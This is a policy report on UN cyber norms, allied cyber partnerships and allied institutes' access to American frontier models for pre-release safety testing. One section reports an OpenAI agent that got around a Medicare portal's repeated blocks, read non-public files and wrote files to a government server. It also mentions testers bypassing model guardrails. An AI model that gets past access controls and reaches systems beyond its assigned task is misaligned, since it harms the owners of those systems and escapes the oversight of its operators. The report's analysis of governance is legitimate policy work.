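The reporting norm has become more urgent. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said the time between discovering a flaw and using it in an attack had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The 2021 guidance recommends clear reporting procedures and suggests states consider legal protection for researchers who look for flaws.

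### What happened to the norms after 2025

From 2021 to 2025, a UN working group open to all member states discussed how to apply the norms and whether to add to them. The group adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025 (United Nations, 2025). In it, states reaffirmed the 11 norms, which remain voluntary. The General Assembly endorsed the report and set up a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, to continue the work.

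States did not agree on any new norms. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026) describes a long dispute over whether any were needed. In 2023, Britain, the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia, South Korea and the EU argued that the existing norms were sufficient and that governments should focus on following them. Russia, Iran, Cuba and others wanted a binding treaty. Opponents of a treaty replied that the real problem was that states did not comply with what they had already agreed.

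Allies also disagree about norm (c). The EU and the Netherlands say international law already obliges a state to act against harmful cyber activity from its territory, while Portugal and Israel treat this as a voluntary expectation. If a state knowingly does nothing, the victim can complain in either case, but may be owed compensation only if the state had a legal duty to act.

EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* points out that the working group had no mandate on AI. The group's final report still discussed AI as a threat. States observed that language models had made malicious activity easier, and they stressed the need to keep AI systems and their training data safe. South Africa proposed a norm against AI-powered cyber operations and attacks on AI systems, but the proposal did not win consensus.

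The new forum has started slowly. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments* reports that one early meeting ended without agreement on an agenda or on who should help run the forum's working groups. At the first full session, in July 2026, Russia again called for binding agreements, according to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). The forum's specialist groups are due to meet from 7 December, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. AI will probably get more attention there than it did in the working group, partly because the forum's chair also co-chairs the UN's new dialogue on AI governance.

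### Partnerships between two allies

Alongside the norms, the 2015 experts recommended that states name contact officials, consult regularly, exchange information about incidents and help countries that ask for training. They also suggested building on existing partnerships, and allies have done much of this work in pairs.

In January 2022, Australia and Britain agreed a Cyber and Critical Technology Partnership. They promised to coordinate their cyber sanctions, so that hostile states would face heavier consequences for attacks, and to help countries in the Indo-Pacific strengthen their defences. Two years later, on the same day, Australia, Britain and the United States imposed sanctions on Aleksandr Ermakov, a Russian, over the theft of data on millions of customers of the Australian health insurer Medibank.

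The United States and South Korea agreed a cybersecurity framework in April 2023, mainly with North Korea in mind. Their presidents said that the alliance applied to cyberspace and that officials would discuss when a cyber attack might trigger the two countries' defence treaty. Their four priorities were deterring adversaries, protecting critical infrastructure, fighting cybercrime and securing cryptocurrency. American and South Korean officials were already meeting regularly in a working group on North Korean hacking.

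Britain and South Korea formed a Strategic Cyber Partnership in November 2023. It covers resilience, shared international interests, and detecting and deterring threats. The same week, the two countries' cyber agencies jointly warned about North Korean attacks through software suppliers and published technical details that companies could use.

AI was marginal in all three agreements. The Australian-British one covers "critical technology", which Australia takes to include AI, but none of the four American-Korean priorities or the headings of the British-Korean partnership is about AI. The governments do not seem to have formally renewed any of the three in 2025 or 2026. They have instead put AI into separate texts, such as the May 2026 memorandum between Britain and Australia and the Technology Prosperity Deal between the United States and South Korea.

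Because allies deal with cyber security and AI separately, their agreements do not fit well when one ally's AI company causes an accident in another ally's network. Cyber partnerships usually assume that the attacker is a hostile state or a criminal, and the AI memoranda are mostly about testing and research.

The cooperation has continued under President Trump. In August 2025, for example, the United States, Japan and South Korea issued a joint statement about North Koreans who use false identities, and sometimes AI tools, to get remote technology jobs.

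### One joint attribution, step by step

Allies use the norms most visibly through joint attribution, in which several governments publicly blame the same state or group. In 2021, for example, they accused China over the Microsoft Exchange hack.

On 2 March 2021, Microsoft announced that hackers were using previously unknown flaws in Exchange, its email server software. It released fixes and blamed a group it called Hafnium, which it assessed to be state-sponsored and operating from China. Other hackers then rushed to exploit the same flaws before organisations could install the fixes. Britain later said that over a quarter of a million servers were affected.

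The company's evidence came from the attackers' methods, targets and infrastructure. Governments could add secret intelligence, which the Five Eyes countries routinely share. They took another four and a half months to make a joint accusation. On 19 July they released coordinated statements, but did not all accuse China of the same thing:

| Who | What they said about the Exchange attack |
|---|---|
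| United States | Hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security did it ("high degree of confidence") |
| Britain | Chinese state-backed hackers did it ("almost certain") |
| Australia | China's Ministry of State Security exploited the flaws |
| EU | The activity came from Chinese territory |
| NATO | The alliance "acknowledged" that some members had blamed China |

The EU relied on norm (c), urging China not to let anyone use its territory for malicious activity. This let the EU criticise Beijing without accusing it of ordering the attack. All member states had to accept the statement, and some have much more trade with China to lose than others. South Korea, an American ally that also depends heavily on trade with China, did not join the accusation.

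The governments called the attack reckless or irresponsible but did not identify a rule of international law that it had broken. One likely reason is that much of the operation was espionage, which allies conduct too. A legal accusation would also have invited demands for proof, and the governments did not publish their intelligence. The 2015 experts had said that accusations against states "should be substantiated", but did not say how. Russia has demanded "undisputable technical facts" at the UN. Kastelic reports that China, Cuba and Pakistan have proposed an international body to decide who is responsible.

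The United States released technical advice on Chinese hacking methods the same day and announced criminal charges against four Chinese nationals over a separate campaign. It imposed no sanctions over the Microsoft Exchange hack. China denied responsibility.

More recent attributions have followed a similar pattern. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries named three Chinese companies that they said had supported attacks on telecommunications networks. On 13 July 2026, EU members and allies condemned attacks by groups that they said Russia controlled, according to Romania's statement in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

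### Does blaming a state change what it does?

The best-known evidence that accusations can work comes from the security company FireEye. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), it examined 262 intrusions by 72 groups it suspected of links to China and found that the number of intrusions had fallen sharply since mid-2014. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, and in September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed not to steal commercial secrets by cyber means.

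The decline began before the agreement, so the agreement cannot explain all of it. FireEye partly credited American pressure and public exposure, but also cited Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military. The company could count only the intrusions it detected, and more careful hackers would have been harder to find. The Exchange attack came less than seven years after the charges, which suggests any deterrent effect was limited or temporary.

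Accusations may be useful even if the accused state ignores them. The political scientist Martha Finnemore and the lawyer Duncan Hollis argue in *Beyond Naming and Shaming* (2020) that accusations can help establish what counts as unacceptable behaviour. They can also prompt defenders to act, particularly when governments publish technical details. These benefits are plausible but hard to measure, since nobody can observe how a state would have behaved if its victims had kept quiet.

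### The OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

An incident disclosed in September 2026 tested the norms in a way their drafters had not planned for. On 18 June, researchers at OpenAI had an internal model look up information about public spending on medicine. A website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, repeatedly blocked the model's requests. Anthony Albanese said in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) that the model got around the blocks, read public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server.

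The site held statistics, and neither the government nor OpenAI found evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

The delay angered the government more than the damage did:

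- **18 June:** The agent enters the portal.
- **11 August:** OpenAI discovers the breach while reviewing its models' past behaviour. It had begun the review after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and others in July.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for reports of security flaws.
- **15 September:** Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency.
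- **19–20 September:** Albanese hears about it.
- **24 September:** Albanese tells the public.

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that 84 days passed between the breach and the email. OpenAI took 54 days to notice what its agent had done and another 30 to tell the Australians. HeadTopics reports that Marles had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the email arrived. Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that Australian officials added to the delay by acting slowly.

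OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had also hacked a New South Wales government website in June. By then the company was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review and had notified over 100 organisations, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*.

### What Canberra and Washington said

Albanese complained to OpenAI and did not publicly blame the US government. He phoned Altman to express Australia's "extreme concern" and announced a taskforce that included the Australian Signals Directorate and the country's new AI Safety Institute. OpenAI apologised and promised its own task force in Australia, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports.

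The US government seems to have made no public comment on the Australian case, although AI agents had also entered websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026) contrasts Albanese's and Trump's positions at the UN that week. Albanese called for international action on AI, and Australia joined more than 20 countries in a statement supporting global standards and human control. Trump attacked calls to slow AI down. Still, the US government treated AI's hacking abilities as a security problem that autumn, when it asked developers to withhold new models from British testers.

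### What an ally owes when its company is the intruder

Norm (f) hardly applies to the portal, because the US government did not conduct the intrusion or knowingly support it, and there is no public evidence that the agent damaged or disrupted the service. Norm (h) also fits poorly, since a site for non-sensitive statistics is probably not critical infrastructure, and Australia is not known to have formally requested help.

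Norm (c) comes closer, but it has two problems. First, it applies only if the state knows about the act, and the US government could hardly have known about the breach in June when OpenAI itself did not know until August. Second, it covers only "internationally wrongful acts". Under international law, conduct is wrongful in this sense only if a state is responsible for it, and a state is not normally responsible for a private company's conduct unless it directed or controlled that conduct. The 2021 guidance says that states should also not permit a "non-State actor" to commit such acts from their territory, but it does not explain how a company acting alone could commit one.

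If Australia had invoked the norm anyway, Washington would have been expected under the guidance only to acknowledge the notice and help establish the facts. The intrusion was over by September, so there was nothing left to stop. Washington could still have made sure that OpenAI kept its records and searched for other victims, though the company appears to have done the search without being told to.

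Washington may find future cases harder to dismiss, because since the summer of 2026 it has known that American companies' agents sometimes break into other people's systems. That doesn't mean it would know about a particular intrusion, but an ally could reasonably ask what it had done to make the next one less likely.

The reporting norm, norm (j), fits the facts best. OpenAI reported the flaw to the address a researcher would use, although it had also exploited the flaw. Under the norm, governments should encourage such reports, but it sets no deadline and does not specify who should receive them. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that disclosure was left to the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome a law that made reporting compulsory.

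Norm (b), on weighing all the evidence, also proved useful. Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files* reports that the authorities were investigating why government systems had missed the intrusion. If they had noticed it in June, they would have seen an unknown intruder reading and writing files on a government server, and could easily have mistaken it for a hostile state. OpenAI's admission settled who was responsible, but a less honest company might have said nothing.

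Some norms that failed at the UN would have covered the case more directly. Iran proposed that states "exercise due control over their companies and platforms", and Bangladesh wanted states to hold private entities on their territory accountable. Allies had good reasons to be wary, particularly of Iran's text, which could have justified controls on social media. But they had argued that the existing norms were sufficient, and Australia could make very little use of those norms against an American company.

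Australia therefore turned to domestic law. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including compulsory reporting within a fixed time, a regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties, and work on a possible crime of failing to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Under existing law, the agent had apparently committed no offence. The Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

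These laws may be hard to enforce in a similar case. The agent was an internal model that OpenAI's researchers were using, not a product on sale in Australia. Tests before release might also have missed the problem, because a company can connect a model to the internet for its own work long before its planned release.

A bilateral cyber partnership could fill part of this gap without a new UN norm. Two allies could agree that each will press its AI companies to report any intrusion they cause in the other country within a set number of hours. The reports would go to that country's national cyber agency rather than a public mailbox. Both governments already have officials who handle urgent cyber incidents, but the governments would need to agree that an accident by an ally's company is a reason to call those officials.

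## Allied testers' access to American models

A foreign institute can test an American model before release only if the developer offers access and the US government does not object. Before 2026 there was little public sign that it had objected. In June 2026 it barred all foreigners from two Anthropic models by legal order, and in September it asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them.

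### How a foreign institute gets a model early

No law sets out the procedure, so the institute and the developer work it out between themselves, usually in four steps:

1. They sign a voluntary agreement. UK AISI has one with OpenAI, one with Anthropic and others with further developers.
2. They agree terms for a particular model: which version the testers get, whether it comes with its safeguards, and who may read the results.
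3. The institute tests the model for a limited time, often while the developer is still finishing it.
4. The institute reports what it found, and the developer decides what to fix and when to launch.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) indicates the scale of the third step. In the weeks before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, UK AISI, the US government, private testers and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get around the model's safeguards.

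The fourth step gives the institute no veto. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a House of Lords debate on 16 June in which one peer complained that UK AISI had found ways past the guardrails, including to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister did not dispute this, and said the government had advised British companies about the risks. Anthropic said no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Both accounts could be right, because a tester can get some harmful answers without finding a universal jailbreak.

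Outsiders often can't tell which models the institute has seen. Google gave it early access to Gemini 3, and in January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, declined to say, replying that the government does not give "a running commentary" on what it tests (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

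A developer can stop the process by not offering its next model. Its home government can stop it with a binding order or an informal request. A request may work nearly as well as an order, because developers want government contracts and do not want new restrictions. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the defence think tank RUSI, makes the same point, arguing that a company the government has just labelled a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse. The Pentagon gave Anthropic that label in March 2026, after a dispute over how the armed forces could use the company's models.

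### The export order of June 2026

In April, UK AISI evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to a group of companies and agencies called Project Glasswing so they could fix flaws in their own software. It was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. About a week after Anthropic announced the model, two British ministers wrote to business leaders about it, warning that AI was becoming able to do hacking work that had previously needed rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*). A government without its own testers would have had to rely on Anthropic's word for this.

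On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a successor. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, went to the public. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the company a letter requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

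Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026) describes the measure as the first export control on specific AI models. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos earlier that month, after weeks of negotiation, but the order ended that offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

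The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it gave the same task to eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and all eight wrote equivalent code. If so, the bypass added nothing to what attackers could already do. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but other people could check it because two of the models came from OpenAI and one from Moonshot AI.

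### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company, confidentially, that it needs a licence to export something. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
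- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second ground fits the order badly because the regulation concerns particular countries, while the order applied to every foreign person, apparently including the staff of allied institutes.

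A more basic problem is that using a model remotely may not be an export, because the user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never receives the model. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

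The government's best reply is probably that a rival can copy the technology by training on enough of a model's answers, which is called distillation, so giving access begins to look like handing the technology over. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed in court. The rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States cover a program's source code but not the version that runs on a computer, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from that version.

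A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the order a week later, which may have removed the need for a ruling. Whether remote access counts as an export still matters to allied testers. If it does not, Washington would need a different law to stop a developer from giving UK AISI an account. Washington would have a much stronger case for treating a transfer of the model's weights as an export, since anyone who has the weights has the technology itself.

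### How the order ended

Commerce relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, and it exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June it removed the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless requests more often.

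Anthropic agreed to Lutnick's conditions that it look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards for future ones and report malicious activity, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*. Commerce reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

Anthropic also promised "designated government partners" more early access to important new models, along with staff and computing power to help test them. These promises appeared in a section about working with the US government. Anthropic's statement on the day of the order had named UK AISI among the testers of Fable 5, but the post announcing the settlement mentioned only CAISI.

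The order did little direct harm to British testing, because UK AISI had already examined both models before their launch. It did more damage to allies' expectations of access, because it showed that Washington could cut them all off in an evening. In the same month, Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to approved partners. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that OpenAI complied, but said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

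### The September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, though this is hard to verify because the government does not say what it tests. American organisations got access, but Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told MPs that Anthropic had not let any organisation outside the United States use the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after long negotiations, but did not get Mythos 5.1.

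OpenAI, by contrast, gave UK AISI its GPT-6 Astra model to test before releasing it in early September. British access at that point therefore depended on which company had built the model.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the president. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model" (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). That is hard to reconcile with the British tests of GPT-6 Astra, unless American agencies had already tested it. Officials may have applied the policy unevenly, or the policy may have been newer than the official implied.

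The story came out at an awkward time for Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, who had met President Trump in New York two days earlier. On that trip, he promoted UK AISI as a leader in AI safety and Britain as an "honest broker" between countries. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request, while the government played down its likely effect.

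On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) says developers could again give the British early access without upsetting the administration. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the reversal to lobbying by Narayan, who had become AI minister. According to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan later said that British officials had worked on the problem for weeks with the US government and the companies, including at the UN and at a gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland.

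The day after the Telegraph's report, Narayan announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This was weak evidence of the reversal, because Politico had not named Google among the companies that received the request. Narayan did not list the other models or say whether Mythos 5.1 was one of them. The two newspaper reports were 17 days apart, but by the second one the British had gone without Anthropic's most powerful model for nearly six weeks.

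The US government does not appear to have published the request or its reversal, so allies have no text setting out how long an American review may take, which models it covers or what would lead the White House to ask again. The Indian Express reports that Narayan said he was confident of continued access, but also that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

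### The case for testing at home first

The White House wanted American systems to be secure before the companies shared their models with partners. This is a reasonable aim. If a new model can find unknown flaws in software that runs power stations, each person given access makes a leak a little more likely, and the power stations stay vulnerable until someone fixes the software. Even friendly governments spy, and some might use an unreleased model to find flaws for their own purposes.

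Protecting offensive operations may also have been a motive. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the NSA use Mythos in operations against adversaries. A foreign institute that published a detailed evaluation of such a model could show those adversaries what to expect.

But American systems run much of the same software as British ones, so British testers could help find the flaws that the US government wants fixed. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that UK AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI. Making the larger team wait for the smaller one probably delays the discovery of problems.

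Allied testers can also lose early access because American agencies test first, even if no one refuses them access. If the agencies use all 30 days that Trump's June executive order allows and the company launches the model the next day, British testers can test it only once it is public. They could test it before release only if the company delayed the launch or the two governments tested at the same time.

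The British government replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could deal with them alone. It avoided criticising Washington or Anthropic, which was probably sensible while it was trying to regain access, but this left others to make the stronger arguments.

Some of those arguments came from the United States. In an August letter, members of the US Senate (2026) warned that companies and governments might turn to Chinese or other foreign models if a "black-box" process could suddenly cut off American ones. RUSI describes the same danger and notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. An ally that switches to open-weight Chinese models gets more reliable access, because nobody can withdraw a file it has downloaded, but it also has less reason to share test results with Washington.

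### Whether goodwill is enough

Several critics concluded that Britain's institute depended on promised access that others could withdraw. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought Washington increasingly saw its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a British-led network that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride called any British strategy that relies on UK AISI for more than two years "unserious".

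The Next Web argues instead that one withheld model might be a single decision and not a policy. The events of the following weeks support both sides. The White House did have a policy, at least for a while, but dropped it after lobbying by an ally, and the institute tested important models before and afterwards. Goodwill has produced a lot of access since 2024, but the institute cannot plan around it because neither the company nor the White House has to give notice or reasons.

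### Legal powers

British ministers moved closer to legislating during 2026. In the June debate, when asked for a power to delay dangerous models, the minister pointed to the regulators of particular industries. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan promised in October to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, objected that the announcement contained no new power, timetable or obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

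Within two weeks the government had proposed a firmer measure, a new clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and impose sanctions if they refuse. It could cover a developer if, for instance, an energy company or data centre used its model. The clause therefore seems better suited to models already used in Britain than to those only their developers have used.

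In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British safeguards. It wanted an AI safety and security bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law, its proposed regulator could also pause high-risk training and testing, so the rules would apply long before a model's launch.

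A British law requiring developers to hand over new models would have done little against the June export order. If UK AISI had used such a law to request Mythos 5 on 13 June, Anthropic would have had to break either British law or the American order. It would surely have obeyed the American order, because the US government can prosecute its executives and regulates its whole business.

The law could also delay the models it was meant to cover. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Regulation may not explain all of those delays, but a company facing a compulsory test might launch in Britain later, or not at all. For British firms trying to find flaws before attackers do, a few months' delay could matter more than a better evaluation.

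The EU's experience suggests that the legal power to demand access does not replace negotiation. The EU AI Office has that power, but the EU got access to Mythos 5 through talks, with ENISA doing the testing, and even then it did not get the latest version.

### An agreement between governments

The American government can override a developer's consent, so allies could also ask the government for a promise on access. Governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced models around the G7 summit in June, but they reached no agreement at the meeting.

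An agreement would need fairly specific terms to prevent a repeat of 2026. The United States could promise to let listed institutes test alongside CAISI, or to finish its own review within a fixed number of days. It could also exempt those institutes in advance from any future export order. Such exemptions are practical, since Commerce's letter of 26 June restored access for chosen partners while the general order stayed in force. The agreement could also require Washington to give written notice and a reason whenever it asked a company to withhold a model.

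RUSI's broader recommendation is shared standards on who gets access to a model, how and when. Each company now negotiates alone with its government and can easily feel pressure to give way. A common standard would make it easier to refuse an unusual demand, because the company could point to rules that its competitors also follow.

The main obstacle is that Washington would be limiting its own freedom in return for benefits it may think it already has. It would probably insist on a non-binding text like the existing memoranda. A list of trusted partners would also leave out some allies, and Chatham House warns that the G7 idea would increase fears of a security gap between countries with access and those without. The developer would still have to agree.

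### Work that needs no early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI should rely less on early access to models. They suggest that it help build a British AI testing industry, with its Inspect software as a common tool, and set the requirements for testing in critical infrastructure. An accreditation body could then certify firms that meet those requirements. They also want UK AISI to research neglected problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions, or how to verify that others are keeping an agreement on AI.

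None of this depends on an American company's launch schedule, and neither do evaluations of released models, such as the British-American assessment of Kimi K3. RUSI adds that people may overrate testing before release, because benchmarks are often harmless stand-ins for real attacks and do not show how a model performs in an actual operation.

An institute that starts testing on launch day can no longer help to fix a model before the public gets it. It may also find it harder to recruit, since access to unreleased models is one of the few things a government can offer researchers who could earn far more at a company. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against overstretching the institute's technical staff, and building an industry would take time that they now spend on tests.

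Some British politicians want to go further and build a model in Britain. In the Lords, Lionel Tarassenko relayed the Alan Turing Institute's view that it could lead the training of a British model for millions of pounds rather than billions of dollars. The government preferred to spread its £1.6 billion for sovereign AI across companies and hardware. A British model would give hospitals or ministries something to use if Washington cut off their access to American models again. It would not help UK AISI find out what the newest American model can do, and attackers would use whichever model was best.

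### What allies tried next

Allies have mostly responded by working with one another. None of these efforts gives an institute the right to test a particular model, but each could affect a different part of the problem.

| Initiative | Who joined | Who did not | What it could change about access |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Middle powers" cooperation, since April 2026 | Britain, which named France, Germany and Canada as partners | The United States and China, the two powers that dominate AI | Institutes could pool staff, methods and findings |
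| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September 2026 | 22 leaders, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, Spain and the European Commission | The United States, China, Britain and France | Developers would have to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, 9 November 2026 | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | The United States, China, Google and Meta | Signatories would support outside testing "where appropriate" |
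| Britain's G20 presidency, 2027 | The G20 includes the United States and China | No text to sign yet | Members could agree common principles for testing |

The middle powers can do most of their work without Washington's permission. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, insisted in April that this work would not weaken Britain's ties with the United States, home to the five companies that control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, Reuters reported. That concentration limits what the middle powers can do alone. Four institutes that share their findings learn more from each model they can test, but they have nothing to share if none of them gets access. Their governments might do better by bargaining together, since a developer would find it harder to ignore several large markets than one.

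Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control three days before the news of the White House request. Its signatories ask for mandatory testing before deployment, shared reports of serious incidents and perhaps a new UN institution that would bring governments together when AI crosses agreed thresholds. The call is not binding and does not define those thresholds (Hindustan Times, 2026), but the signatories could still write its testing requirement into their own laws. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) explains that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wanted them to go much further by licensing developers and barring those that fail basic safety requirements from their markets.

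Britain did not sign, although its institute has the most to gain from guaranteed access. It may have judged that signing would annoy Washington during Burnham's visit, or that a mediator should not take sides. Staying out did not prevent the White House request, though it may have helped to reverse it.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call, which gives it an advantage over the other initiatives. Allies can cite a public promise when they ask either company to test a model. But The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company could also decide that outside testing was not "appropriate" for a model its government wanted kept in the country. Signing is also a poor guide to which companies share their models. Google did not sign, yet UK AISI was testing one of Google's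 newest models in October.

Only the G20 would bring Washington into the discussion. Burnham has said AI will be the main focus of Britain's presidency, and he wants "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is collecting evidence on how Britain could use the year to secure a global convention on AI safety and security. Trump has dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", and the G20 works by consensus, so he could block any text he disliked. A proposal narrower than a convention, such as a limit on how long one government may hold a model back from another's testers, would deal directly with what happened in September.

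## Safety clauses inside trade and technology deals

Some governments have included cooperation on AI testing in much larger agreements about trade, investment and technology. The clearest example is the Technology Prosperity Deal that Britain and the United States signed on 18 September 2025. The United States suspended it within three months because of disputes over food standards, digital taxes and online safety rules. The two countries' AI institutes kept working together, so the suspension probably did them little harm, and the clause about them had probably added little.

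### One clause among 27

President Trump and Keir Starmer, then prime minister, signed the deal during Trump's state visit to Britain. It covers AI, civil nuclear power, quantum technology and a mixed group of other subjects, including 6G networks and research security. Lentini and Adam (2025), in *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, counted 27 commitments for BritishAmerican Business, a lobby group for companies that operate in both countries. The one on CAISI and UK AISI is the last of eight on AI. The other seven concern:

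- joint research programmes that use AI for science, especially medicine and fusion energy
- automated laboratories and shared computing
- AI for space missions
- "pro-innovation" policy and the adoption of British and American AI
- exports of chips, data centres and models
- secure infrastructure and new hardware
- training for workers.

In the eighth, the governments say they intend to advance the partnership between the institutes by working towards best practice in metrology and standards for AI models, improving understanding of what the most advanced models can do, and exchanging staff. Metrology is the science of measurement, which for AI includes questions such as how much a model's score would change if testers repeated the test, and whether the same score from two laboratories means the same thing.

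The full text, in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, is much more specific about nuclear power than about the institutes. The two governments aim to review reactor designs within two years, license sites within one, and stop depending on Russian nuclear fuel by the end of 2028. For quantum technology, they plan a named taskforce and a competition for researchers. The clause on the institutes has no date, number or named product, so it will be much harder to check whether they have improved their "understanding" than whether Britain still uses Russian fuel. The word "safety" appears only once in the deal, in the part on nuclear power.

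### How food standards came to affect AI testing

Under Section III, the deal creates no legally binding obligations and commits neither government to spend anything. Either government can leave by giving written notice, normally 180 days ahead. The deal does not affect existing agreements, including the 2024 memorandum between the institutes.

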